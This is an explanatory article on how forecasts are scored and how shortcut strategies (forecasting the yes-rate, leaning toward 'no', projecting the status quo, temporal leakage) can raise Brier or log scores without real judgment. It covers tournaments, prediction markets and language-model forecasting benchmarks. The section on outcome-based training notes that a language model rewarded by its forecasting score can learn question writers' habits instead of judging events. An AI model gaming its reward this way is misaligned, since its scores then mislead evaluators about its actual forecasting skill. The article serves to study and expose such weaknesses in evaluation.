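# Shortcut strategies that raise forecasting scores without real judgment

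## How are forecasts scored, and when does a good score come from a shortcut?

Judgmental forecasting means weighing the available evidence to put probabilities on future events, such as the result of an election or the verdict in a trial. Both people in organised contests and language models now do this, and they are scored by comparing their probabilities with what happened. The score should measure judgment about the events, but it can also reflect the habits of the question writers, the detailed rules for resolving the questions, or the way a leaderboard picks its winner. A shortcut is a policy that gets its score from regularities like these. How much it raises the score depends on how the points are counted.

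### From question to score

Forecasts are usually scored on binary questions, which an organiser eventually resolves as "yes" or "no". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reprints a template that ForecastBench, a benchmark of AI forecasting, uses for some of its questions: will the daily average temperature at a certain French weather station be higher on one date than on an earlier one? Suppose the station is in Brest and the dates are 1 April and 15 April. The question writer has to set the resolution criteria, which are the written rules for what counts as "yes", by which date and according to which source. In this example, the criteria specify the station, the two days, the daily average (not the afternoon high) and the database that publishes the readings. A tie counts as "no", because "higher" excludes it. Forecasters submit their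 probabilities on 1 April. The organiser looks up the two readings after 15 April and resolves the question, and nobody can compute a score before then.

Forecasting tournaments such as those on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus post questions of this kind, collect probabilities and rank the participants. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the answer is "yes", and the price serves as the crowd's probability. Language-model benchmarks test AI systems on questions that often come from these tournaments and markets. Testers can wait for the events to happen or run a backtest, which uses questions whose outcomes the tester already knows but the forecaster should not.

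The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to a warmer day in Brest scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the day is warmer and 0.7² = 0.49 if it isn't. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score and added the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", which gives exactly twice the modern figure.

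The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher is better. The same 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the day is warmer and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if not. The log and Brier scores diverge at extreme probabilities. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by a further 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong, whereas no single Brier penalty can exceed 1. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel's (2025) review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

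The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes q and reports p expects a Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The expected log score is also best when p = q.

### What a constant forecast earns

Now take a forecaster who gives the same probability p to every question in a set without reading any of them. Let b be the yes-rate, the share of questions in the set that resolve "yes". On that share the forecaster loses (1 − p)², and on the rest p², so the average is

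b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b − 2bp + p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The term b(1 − b) depends only on the question set, and (p − b)² is the penalty for getting the yes-rate wrong. Brier illustrated this with ten days, three of them wet. On the modern scale, a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on those days, and a constant 20% scores 0.22. The real forecasts for the same days scored 0.095.

Forecasting 50% on every question earns a Brier score of 0.25 on any question set, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives that figure for an unskilled predictor. A forecaster who learns only the share of questions that resolve "yes", b, and forecasts b every time improves on that score by (0.5 − b)². The improvement is 0.04 when 30% of questions resolve "yes" and 0.16 when 10% do. In practice, its size depends on the yes-rates of real tournaments.

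A raw Brier score is hard to interpret on its own. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 100 questions, half with a base rate (how often events of a given kind happen) of 50% and half with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but gives 50% on every coin-flip question scores 0.125. Another forecaster has no insight into the rare events but lowers the score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15. This forecaster scores about 0.1 overall and ranks higher, because lower Brier scores are better.

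### Calibration and discrimination

Most forecasters do vary their answers, and statisticians describe them by splitting the Brier score into three parts. Sort the n forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. In group k, let n_k be the number of questions, x_k the stated probability and y_k the share that resolved "yes". *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes out the decomposition, which goes back to a 1973 paper by Murphy:

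Brier score = (1/n) Σ n_k(x_k − y_k)² − (1/n) Σ n_k(y_k − b)² + b(1 − b)

The added sum measures miscalibration, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The subtracted sum measures discrimination, which grows as the forecaster separates questions that resolve "yes" from those that resolve "no". The remaining term is the uncertainty inherent in the set of questions.

Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes". A forecaster says 60% on 40 of the questions, and 24 of those resolve "yes". The forecaster says 10% on the other 60, and 6 of those resolve "yes". Miscalibration is zero because both forecasts match the observed frequencies. Discrimination is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, so the Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.06 = 0.15.

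A forecaster who says 30% every time has only one group, in which the stated probability, the observed frequency and the yes-rate are all 30%. Miscalibration and discrimination are both zero, which leaves a score of 0.21. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that constantly forecasting the yes-rate, b, is the only way to get zero for both. Without discrimination, every group resolves "yes" at rate b, and with perfect calibration, every stated probability must equal that rate.

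A forecaster can therefore be perfectly calibrated by knowing only what share of the questions will resolve yes. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question per cardinal asking whether he will become pope. A forecaster who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than 10%, but has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

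The same thing happens with real classifiers. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image-recognition models that had looked excellent when judged by calibration error alone. On one standard set of images, the method cut miscalibration by a factor of seven but more than doubled the Brier score, because it lost so much discrimination.

Good discrimination does not prove that a forecaster used judgment. The forecaster who said 60% on forty questions may have studied the events, but would have scored the same by picking out those forty from a phrase that the question writer tends to use when the answer is "yes".

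### The test of change

Identifying a shortcut takes an experiment, because neither the score nor its decomposition will reveal one. Researchers can change the regularity that may be producing the score while keeping the events as uncertain as before. If the forecaster's advantage then disappears, the policy was a shortcut.

The tester chooses what to change based on which shortcut they suspect. If they suspect a forecaster is relying on how often the answer is "yes", they can reverse half the questions, so that "Will it rain?" becomes "Will it stay dry?" This doesn't make the weather harder to predict. Someone who gave rain a 30% chance gives a dry day 70% and gets the same score, while someone who had only noticed that the answer is usually "no" can no longer use that pattern. If the tester suspects the forecaster is relying on the wording, they can rephrase the questions without changing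 what they ask. If they suspect the forecaster is copying the crowd, they can hide the crowd's forecast. Metaculus does this for an opening period on many tournament questions, because copying the crowd would otherwise earn decent scores.

Suppose two weather forecasters work in a city where it rains on 3 days in 10, and neither can tell which days will be wet. An examiner asks them about rain on selected days but favors dry ones, so only 1 in 10 of the selected days is wet. The first forecaster uses the city's long-run records and says 30% every time. The second has looked at the examiner's earlier tests and says 10% every time. By the formula for constant forecasts, the first scores 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 and the second scores 0.09.

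If a random draw from the calendar replaces the examiner, the climate forecaster scores 0.21 and the examiner-watcher 0.25. The examiner-watcher now trails by 0.04 instead of leading by 0.04, so it was using a shortcut. The climate forecaster still beats a constant 50%, and it has that advantage in other cities too. If it rains in Los Angeles on one summer day in 100, the figure that Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique* uses as an illustration, the same method gives a forecast of 1%.

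Both scores in this example got worse under the random draw because a set with 30% wet days has more inherent uncertainty than a set with 10%, so the test measures the advantage, not the raw score. Reversing the questions would not have caught the examiner-watcher, who would have given 90% to "Will it stay dry?" The tester has to guess correctly which regularity the forecaster uses and then alter it.

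The example also shows that a shortcut depends on how a forecaster arrives at the numbers, so the numbers alone may not reveal it. If the examiner had always drawn days at random, both forecasters would have written 30% on every line, one from the weather records and the other from old exam papers.

Passing the test does not prove great skill, either. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible, so the best anyone can do is state the island's own climate average. Suppose the temperature is above some threshold on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. The overall rate is 50%, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, while the islanders' averages score 0.13. Common measures credit the islanders with more skill the more the two climates differ, though nobody on either island can predict which days will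 be warmer. Their averages are not a shortcut, because they are true facts about the islands and would still hold under a different examiner. The problem is the comparison, since a skill score measures a forecaster against a reference forecast and is informative here only if the reference uses each island's own average.

### What a proper score rewards

Brier wanted a scoring scheme that would give forecasters no reason for "playing the system". A proper score rules out one way of playing it, because it removes the advantage of reporting a probability you don't believe. Metaculus contrasts the log score, which is proper, with a naive rule that gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. Under the naive rule, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will show a six scores 0.72 on average by honestly saying 17%, but could raise that to 0.80 by saying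 5%.

But a forecaster can use a shortcut and still report honestly. The forecaster who watches the examiner believes the 10% they write, and is right to, because the chance of rain on a day this examiner asks about is 10%. The climate forecaster's 30% is a better estimate for the city in general, but a proper score rewards accuracy on the exam's questions, so the 10% forecast scores better on average.

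Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove the general result in *The role of the information set for forecasting*. If two forecasters both make the best possible use of their information, and one has all of the other's information plus more, the better-informed forecaster does at least as well in expectation under any strictly proper score. They tie only if the extra information doesn't help predict the outcome once the rest is known. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states a similar result, called information monotonicity.

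The theorem applies to any extra information, whether it concerns the weather or the person who wrote the questions. Under the Brier score, the gain equals the average squared difference between the two forecasters' probabilities. Suppose 30% of a set of questions resolve yes, and a turn of phrase splits the set into equal halves with yes-rates of 40% and 20%. A forecaster who notices the phrase improves their score by 0.1² = 0.01, and a fact about the world that split the set equally well would improve it by the same amount. Switching to another proper score can change the size of this gain, but a designer can eliminate it only by changing the questions or what the forecaster can see.

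### Shortcuts and temporal leakage

A forecaster can also score well by having seen the outcome. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster, and it mostly affects backtests. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, in which the evidence supplied to the forecaster contains later information, from parametric leakage, in which a model's training data already included the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found an example of feature leakage when they searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo and restricted the results to January–September 2024. The search engine returned a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

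Leakage and shortcuts need different fixes. Asking about events that have not happened yet prevents leakage, but a shortcut still works as long as question writers keep the habits it relies on. Rewording a question may break a shortcut, but it won't stop a model from using a result it remembers.

Some inferences are hard to classify as either judgment or a shortcut. Suppose that in 2025 a tester reuses a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 and contains only settled questions can infer "no" without remembering her death. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage and group it with the other leaks. It behaves like a shortcut because it depends on how the tester selected the questions, and it stops working if the tester keeps only questions that could have resolved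 either way by the day of the test.

### Training on outcomes

Shortcuts matter more when the score is used to train the model. In outcome-based training, a language model forecasts questions and receives a reward computed from its score once the outcome is available. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes better-scoring responses more likely. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved events from Polymarket, with the negative Brier score as the main reward. To prevent outcomes from leaking, they used only events from after the model's release and let it search only news articles available by each forecast date. On later events, the Brier score, summed over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626; spreading the probability evenly scores 0.771. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live variant that gives the same kind of reward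 as real events resolve. Ye and colleagues prove that their objective favours the best achievable forecast if no outcomes leak, but their proof allows for regularities in the questions. Because the forecasting reward depends only on the stated probabilities and the outcome, a model can earn it by learning a habit of the question writers, just as it can by reading the news well.

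## How well does a forecaster do by leaning toward "no"?

Most forecasting questions resolve "no", so leaning toward "no" is the easiest habit for a person or a model in training to learn. Metaculus ran a tournament for AI forecasters from 7 January to 15 April 2026, and 67% of its binary questions resolved "no". Metaculus counted 80% in the same series in the second quarter of 2025, and puts the figure for its website's main feed at about 70%. Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* (2026) reports that Polymarket's accuracy page gave 73.3% for all the markets it had resolved.

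### Why "no" prevails

Question writers look for events that would make news, and most news is about change. One question in the 2026 tournament asked whether OpenAI would file its first registration statement for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Asking whether OpenAI would not file before then would have swapped the yes and no answers without changing the uncertainty, but people rarely phrase questions that way.

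Deadlines also make "no" more likely. A listing may be very likely in the long run but unlikely in any given ten weeks, and an event that comes a day late still counts as "no". Platforms often list one event with several deadlines. If the deadlines fall at the end of each month from January to June and the event happens in mid-June, five questions resolve "no" and one resolves "yes".

Platforms also turn a contest among many candidates into many yes/no questions. Polymarket's heading "Presidential Election Winner 2024" covered one market on Donald Trump, another on Kamala Harris and more on other candidates, and only one of them could resolve "yes". In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) counted 614,883 markets that had traded on Polymarket by March 2026, under 255,427 such headings. The largest heading held 144 markets, and the median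 weather heading held seven. If exactly one of seven temperature ranges is right, about 14% of those markets resolve "yes" regardless of the weather.

Splitting contests into separate markets probably doesn't explain the whole excess of "no" resolutions. The average heading held 2.41 markets, so if every heading produced exactly one "yes", about 42% of markets would resolve "yes". Polymarket's own figure is 26.7%. The two counts don't cover exactly the same markets, but the gap suggests that under many headings, none of the listed outcomes happened.

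Questions also tend to resolve "no" when language models write them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write 1,499 questions, starting from news articles and forecasts of company revenue. The questions had to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025, and 70.6% resolved "no". The agents may have learned this lean from questions written by people, but news stories and short deadlines could also produce it on their own.

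### What a constant forecast is worth

Put into the formula for constant forecasts, b(1 − b) + (p − b)², the measured yes-rates give these Brier scores:

| Question set | Yes-rate b | Always b | Always 0% | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AI tournament, second quarter of 2025 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Polymarket, all resolved markets, as reported in 2026 | 0.267 | 0.196 | 0.267 | 0.250 |
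| Bosse and colleagues' questions, late 2025 | 0.29 | 0.207 | 0.292 | 0.250 |
| Metaculus main feed | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| Metaculus AI tournament, spring 2026 | 0.33 | 0.221 | 0.330 | 0.250 |

Always forecasting 0% scores exactly b, the share of questions that resolve "yes", because it loses a full point on each of those and nothing on the rest. It beats a constant 50% only when b is below 0.25. That was true of the 2025 tournament, but on every other set in the table, always forecasting 0% does worse than always forecasting 50%. A milder lean toward "no" is safer. When 33% of questions resolve "yes", any constant forecast between 16% and 50% beats 50%.

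The forecaster also has to guess b in advance. Someone who used the 2025 tournament's 20% in spring 2026 would have scored 0.238, only 0.012 better than a constant 50%, whereas the correct rate would have been 0.029 better. The main feed's 30% would have done better than the tournament's 20%, scoring 0.222.

These amounts are sizable compared with the scores of real forecasters. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, with access to web research, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. The best constant forecast would have scored 0.207, so it could account for about 60% of Flash's improvement on 0.25 and 37% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The models may have made those gains by studying each event, but the raw scores can't show whether they did.

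In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions and compared their forecasts with a constant forecast of the yes-rate. On the questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward, the constant forecast scored about 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did no better than the constant forecast, within the margin of error, and the 7-billion-parameter version did worse, at 0.234.

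That comparison is a little unfair to the models because Li and colleagues computed the yes-rate from the outcomes of the test questions. It also favors some of them. The paper lists training cutoffs after June 2025 for three of the four Claude models, so they may have seen some of the answers.

Scores by topic need the same comparison with a constant forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on weather, scoring 0.126. If those markets came in groups of seven, the median for a Polymarket weather heading, a constant forecast of one in seven would have scored slightly better, at 0.122.

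### Accuracy and the log score

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecaster's favoured answer turns out to be right. Always answering "no" does much better on this measure than on the Brier score. It was 80% accurate in the 2025 tournament and 67% accurate in spring 2026. A constant forecast of 20% or 49% would have had the same accuracy, because both favour "no" every time.

Accuracy can also fail to show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve "yes". A forecaster says 36% on 50 of them, of which 18 resolve "yes", and 4% on the other 50, of which 2 do. Every forecast is below 50% and so counts as a "no", which makes the accuracy 80%, the same as for someone who says 0% on every question. The forecaster's Brier score is better, at 0.134 compared with 0.20 (lower is better).

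Under the log score, a forecaster who gives "yes" a probability of zero scores minus infinity the first time the answer is "yes", and no number of later successes can raise the average. A constant forecast of 1% can also do worse than a constant 50%. If 20% of the answers are "yes", a constant 1% averages −0.93, compared with −0.69 for a constant 50% and −0.50 for a constant 20% (higher is better). A constant forecast has to be above roughly 4% to beat 50% on such a set. If 33% of the answers are "yes", it has to be above roughly 19%.

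In tournaments that rank entrants against each other, the value of leaning toward "no" also depends on what opponents forecast. Metaculus' head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the actual outcome. A constant forecast of 20% would have gained about 19 points per question in the 2025 tournament and about 1 point in spring 2026 against an opponent who always said 50%. It would have gained nothing in either tournament against an opponent who also said 20% every time.

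### A bot that always buys "no"

In April 2026 Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, published a trading program called "Nothing Ever Happens". It buys "no" in non-sports markets on Polymarket when the price is below a ceiling. A "no" contract pays $1 if the market resolves "no" and nothing otherwise. Crispin set the default ceiling at 65 cents and had the bot look for new markets with "no" closer to 50 cents. The program leaves out sports because Polymarket formats many games as yes/no markets, where "no" may only mean that the other team wins.

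Crispin argued that nobody needs to predict anything if 73.4% of Polymarket's markets end in "no". But he told followers not to expect profits, and the bot's code carries a notice that it is for entertainment only. According to the Protos headline, he is losing money, but the article includes no record of the bot's gains and losses.

Crispin acknowledged that the bot has to buy below 73 cents to profit in the long run. If a contract pays $1 in 73.3% of cases, buying it at 75 cents loses 1.7 cents on average, and buying it at 65 cents gains 8.3 cents. But staying below 73 cents doesn't guarantee a profit, because 73.3% is an average over all markets and the bot buys in only some of them.

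Suppose half the markets have a 5% chance of "yes" and the other half have a 48.4% chance. The average is 26.7%, as on Polymarket. If traders price both groups correctly, "no" costs 95 cents in the first group and 51.6 cents in the second. The bot's price ceiling rules out the first group, so it buys only in the second, where "yes" is more likely than average. It wins 51.6% of the time and breaks even before fees.

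The bot can make money only if "no" is cheaper than it should be in the markets it buys. New markets are a sensible place to look, because traders have had little time to move the price. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studied online prediction markets, most of which opened at a default price of 50%. Among markets that were not about their creators' own goals, those priced at 50% during their first week resolved "yes" only 41% to 43% of the time. Those priced at 50% a day before closing resolved "yes" 50% of the time. So an early buyer of "no" could have had an advantage that a late buyer would not.

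### Is "yes" too expensive?

The best evidence comes from Kalshi, a federally regulated US prediction market. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades there between July 2021 and March 2026. They separated markets about a single person or company, such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, from broad markets, such as those on inflation and share indices. For each market, they compared the average price of "yes" over the first 80% of its trading life with the outcome.

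Both kinds of market usually resolved "no", with 30.9% of the single-name markets and 38.4% of the broad ones resolving "yes". But in the broad markets, the price of "yes" was only 0.2 percentage points too high on average. A trader who bought "no" in every broad market would have won most of the bets but made almost nothing, as expected when prices already reflect how often markets resolve "yes".

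In the single-name markets, "yes" was 4.5 points too expensive on average. The error was largest in the middle of the range, where contracts trading in the forties resolved "yes" only 37% of the time. Bartlett and O'Hara also cite a *Wall Street Journal* count of more than 35,000 Kalshi markets on whether someone would mention a particular word or phrase, where "yes" contracts at 50 cents paid out about 40% of the time.

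Some of the evidence on cheap contracts may reflect the favourite–longshot bias, an older pattern in which bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Since "yes" is usually the less likely side, this bias alone could make "no" look underpriced.

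In *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, jonbecker analyzed 72.1 million Kalshi trades and found that "yes" contracts at 1 cent lost 41% on average, while "no" contracts at 1 cent gained 23%. Buyers were overpaying for "yes" in particular, since both contracts are longshots and their low odds can't explain the difference.

The evidence from Polymarket is weaker. Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther examined more than 124 million trades and found that traders favor the default option and "yes", according to the finance publication Investment Officer. But heavy buying of "yes" doesn't prove that "yes" is overpriced, because other traders may sell enough to keep the price accurate.

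Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted 588 million Polymarket trades by price without separating "yes" from "no". Contracts under 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when each market counted equally, but gained 4.1% when each heading, which can group many markets, counted equally. Headings with many markets had lower returns on longshots and dominated the first average. Whether longshots on Polymarket appear overpriced therefore depends on whether a contest with 40 candidates counts once or 40 times.

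Likely outcomes can be overpriced too. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, tested buying "no" on daily maximum temperatures. Longshots were overpriced mainly when the outcome was still far off. In the last 1 to 12 hours, the larger error was the overpricing of "yes" contracts on favourites.

Even where "yes" is clearly overpriced, betting against it is risky. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated what traders on Kalshi's single-name markets earned by posting offers and holding to the end. Those who only took the "no" side against buyers of "yes" made $9.91 million before fees, over twice the $4.58 million from taking both sides. But their results varied more than three times as much from market to market, and their risk-adjusted return was a third lower. Every market in their worst fifth resolved "yes". Some buyers of "yes" know the answer,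 and a trader who sells to every buyer also sells to them.

Correcting the mispricing improves a forecaster's score much less than using the yes-rate does. If forecasts are 4.5 points too high on average, lowering each one by 4.5 points improves the Brier score by 0.045², or about 0.002. If 30% of questions resolve "yes", forecasting 30% on every question instead of 50% improves it by 0.04, about twenty times as much.

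### Knowing the questions and knowing the events

A forecaster who knows nothing else about a question does well to start from the platform's yes-rate. But that rate describes how the platform's questions turn out overall and gives very little information about any particular event. It would not help at all on a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

The difference shows when the answers to several questions depend on each other. If a forecaster applies Polymarket's 26.7% to each of seven temperature ranges, the probabilities add up to 187%, when they should add up to 100% because exactly one range will be right. Someone who understands only that the ranges exclude each other would give each about 14%. Someone who has also looked at a weather forecast would raise one or two of them and lower the rest.

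In the spring 2026 tournament, a forecaster who knew only the share of questions that resolved "yes" would have given a 33% chance both to OpenAI's filing before 15 March and to Anthropic being a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. The Anthropic question resolved "yes". Both forecasts would have helped the average score, but nobody could have used them to decide which event to prepare for.

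## When is predicting the status quo sound judgment, and when is it a shortcut?

Predicting the status quo means forecasting that the present state of affairs will still hold at the deadline. The status quo answer is "no" on most questions, but it is "yes" when the question is whether something will last, as in a ForecastBench template about whether a named swimmer will still hold a certain world record on a given date.

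Sarah Sjöström of Sweden set the 50-metre freestyle record in 2017 and led the event for nearly nine years, according to Swimming World's *Can Sarah Sjostrom Provide Response to New World-Record Marks in 50 Freestyle?* (2026). If someone had asked every month whether she would still hold the record a month later, "yes" would have been right about a hundred times in a row and then wrong once.

Rewording half the questions so that "yes" and "no" swap exposes a forecaster who habitually answers "no", but not one who always predicts the status quo, because that forecaster will answer 99% to "Will she still hold the record?" and 1% to "Will she have lost it?"

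### The case for the status quo

Most things forecasters are asked about last longer than the few weeks or months a question runs. Economists routinely test their models against a no-change forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard benchmark in the field.

Metaculus encouraged its own bots to favor the status quo in its spring 2026 tournament. It entered 65 bots, all with the same prompt but with different language models or research tools. A typical bot searched the internet, ran the prompt five times and combined the answers. Before giving a probability, the model had to write down how much time was left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". Metaculus also told the model in the prompt that good forecasters put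 extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time".

The best of these bots finished 18th out of 173 entrants, so the advice is at least compatible with good forecasting. But all the bots received the same advice, so we can't tell whether it helped by comparing them. The prompt included a statement that the resolution criteria had not yet been satisfied, so on most questions, giving more weight to the status quo would have meant giving more weight to "no". About two-thirds of the tournament's binary questions resolved "no".

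Language models may need reminding to give weight to the status quo. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested them on real events with and without news articles in the prompt. The articles raised accuracy in some subject areas and lowered it in others, and the models' mistakes included giving too much weight to rumours and recent events. News coverage encourages this mistake because journalists report rumours that a minister will resign but seldom report that a minister has stayed in office for another week.

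People can make the same mistake. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders shifted toward expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop tightening monetary policy. Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts by "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). According to its *Not So Fast*, the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Fed had not signalled that it would stop, and they were right.

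This is a single case that the company chose, but it shows that a forecaster has to decide which status quo to project. The Fed was in the middle of a series of rate rises, and the superforecasters expected the rises to continue. Someone who took "no change" to mean an unchanged interest rate would have reached the opposite conclusion.

### From a rate of change to a probability

A careful status quo forecast starts with how often similar situations change. Suppose a country's ministers each have a 2% chance of leaving office in any given month. The chance that a minister stays for three months is 0.98³, so the chance of leaving within three months is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Over m months, it is 1 − 0.98^m.

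Multiplying 2% by the number of months gives almost the same answer as the formula over three months, but over ten years it gives 240%, while the formula gives 91%. A forecaster who understands persistence has to predict that the same minister is very likely to be in office next week and very likely to be gone in a decade.

The table compares the expected Brier scores of a forecaster who works out the chance for each deadline and one who has learned that "about 6%" is a good answer to questions about ministers.

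| Time to deadline | Chance of departure | Forecaster who recalculates | Forecaster who always says 5.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 3 months | 5.9% | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 1 year | 21.5% | 0.169 | 0.193 |
| 3 years | 51.7% | 0.250 | 0.459 |
| 10 years | 91.1% | 0.081 | 0.808 |

Up to three months the two are almost impossible to tell apart. The habit becomes expensive only at deadlines that most tournaments never reach.

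The forecaster then adjusts for what is known about this particular minister. Suppose a newspaper reports that the minister has lost the prime minister's support, and that such reports are four times as common before a departure as at other times. The odds of a departure within three months were 0.059 to 0.941, or about 1 to 16. Multiplying them by four gives about 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. The forecaster still expects the minister to stay, but with less confidence. If the paper prints such stories about every minister, the report is no more common before departures than at other times, and the forecast should stay at 5.9%.

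The rate itself may also change. In 2009 swimmers in high-tech "supersuits" set five men's freestyle records in the 50-metre pool, and the suits were illegal from the start of 2010. Swimming World (2026) reports that all five records survived until at least 2022 and that two still stand. Counting each year that each record stood, that makes three broken records in about 80 years of exposure, or just under 4% a year. But none fell in the first twelve years. From the start of 2022 the rate was more like 17% a year, so a forecaster who relied on the long-run average, and certainly one who had seen only the first twelve years, would have been too confident that the records would last. (Three broken records are not many, and starting the count just before the first one fell exaggerates the jump.)

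The two surviving records shouldn't get the same forecast either. Swimming World judges that David Popovici has made the 200-metre record look less unbeatable, while nobody has come close to the 800-metre record. A forecaster who applied the average rate to both would ignore most of what is known about them.

### What a flat forecast misses

Take 100 questions about whether the status quo will change, and suppose it does in 10 of them. A forecaster who says 10% every time gets an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Another forecaster gives 20 of the questions a 40% chance of change and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. If she is right about both groups, change occurs in 8 of the 20 and 2 of the 80, and she scores 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.0244 = 0.0675.

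Sorting therefore improves the score by 0.0225, which greatly understates its value to someone who has to prepare for the changes. Someone who could prepare for only 20 of the 100 events would cover 8 of the 10 changes by using the sorter's list. The flat forecast gives every event the same probability, so its user would have to choose 20 at random and would cover 2 changes on average. If the questions are independent, the flat forecaster would still score better by luck on about one such set in 25.

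A forecaster can gain the same 0.0225 in Brier score on coin-flip questions if she can split them into equal groups with a 65% and a 35% chance of "yes". Under the log score, she gains 0.097 from sorting the rare changes but only 0.046 from splitting the coin flips.

In an example from Paleka and colleagues, perfect foresight on rare events improves a forecaster's score less than a 0.10 gain on coin flips does. Always predicting 5% already scores 0.0475 on the rare events, and a perfect score is 0, so perfect foresight can gain at most 0.0475 per question.

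The example is less lopsided than it looks, though. Improving the score on coin-flip questions by 0.10 takes a lot of skill, because the forecaster has to sort them into one group with an 82% chance and another with an 18% chance. Paleka and colleagues also write that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for a failure to tell 40% events from 60% events. Telling those apart improves the score by 0.1², or 0.01 per question. Perfect foresight on 1% events improves it by 0.0099, so the claim narrowly holds if there are equal numbers of each. It doesn't hold for 5% events, where perfect foresight improves the score by 0.0475, nearly five times as much as telling 40% events from 60% events.

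When most of a benchmark's questions are about rare changes, a forecaster who understands those changes can score only slightly better than one who ignores them.

### Questions that persistence nearly settles

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains many such questions. Its "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program writes its "dataset questions" by filling fixed templates with entries from five databases, and each question has up to eight deadlines, from 7 days to 10 years away.

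Paleka and colleagues listed the templates in 2025, and several of them have an answer that rarely changes:

- Will a vaccine for a certain disease have been developed by the deadline?
- Will a certain swimmer still hold a world record?
- Will a chess player's Elo rating be at least 1% higher than today?
- Will a country have more than ten times as many events of some kind, such as protests, in the 30 days before the deadline as one plus its recent monthly average?

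The last template requires a very large increase in protests. A country that averages four a month would need more than 50, and one that averages none would need more than 10. A forecaster who knows nothing about the country or about protests can therefore safely give a very low probability.

Predicting the status quo doesn't help with some other templates, such as whether a share price will be higher at the deadline than today, or the question about French weather stations. The answer to both would be "no" if nothing changed, but prices and temperatures almost always change a little, so the forecaster has to predict the direction. For the temperature question, knowing that July is warmer than March is much more useful than knowing today's reading.

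Conflict questions made up 3,220 of the 4,375 dataset questions in the original question bank, but they had far less influence on the scores because Karger and colleagues drew equal numbers of questions from each source for the sets that forecasters answered.

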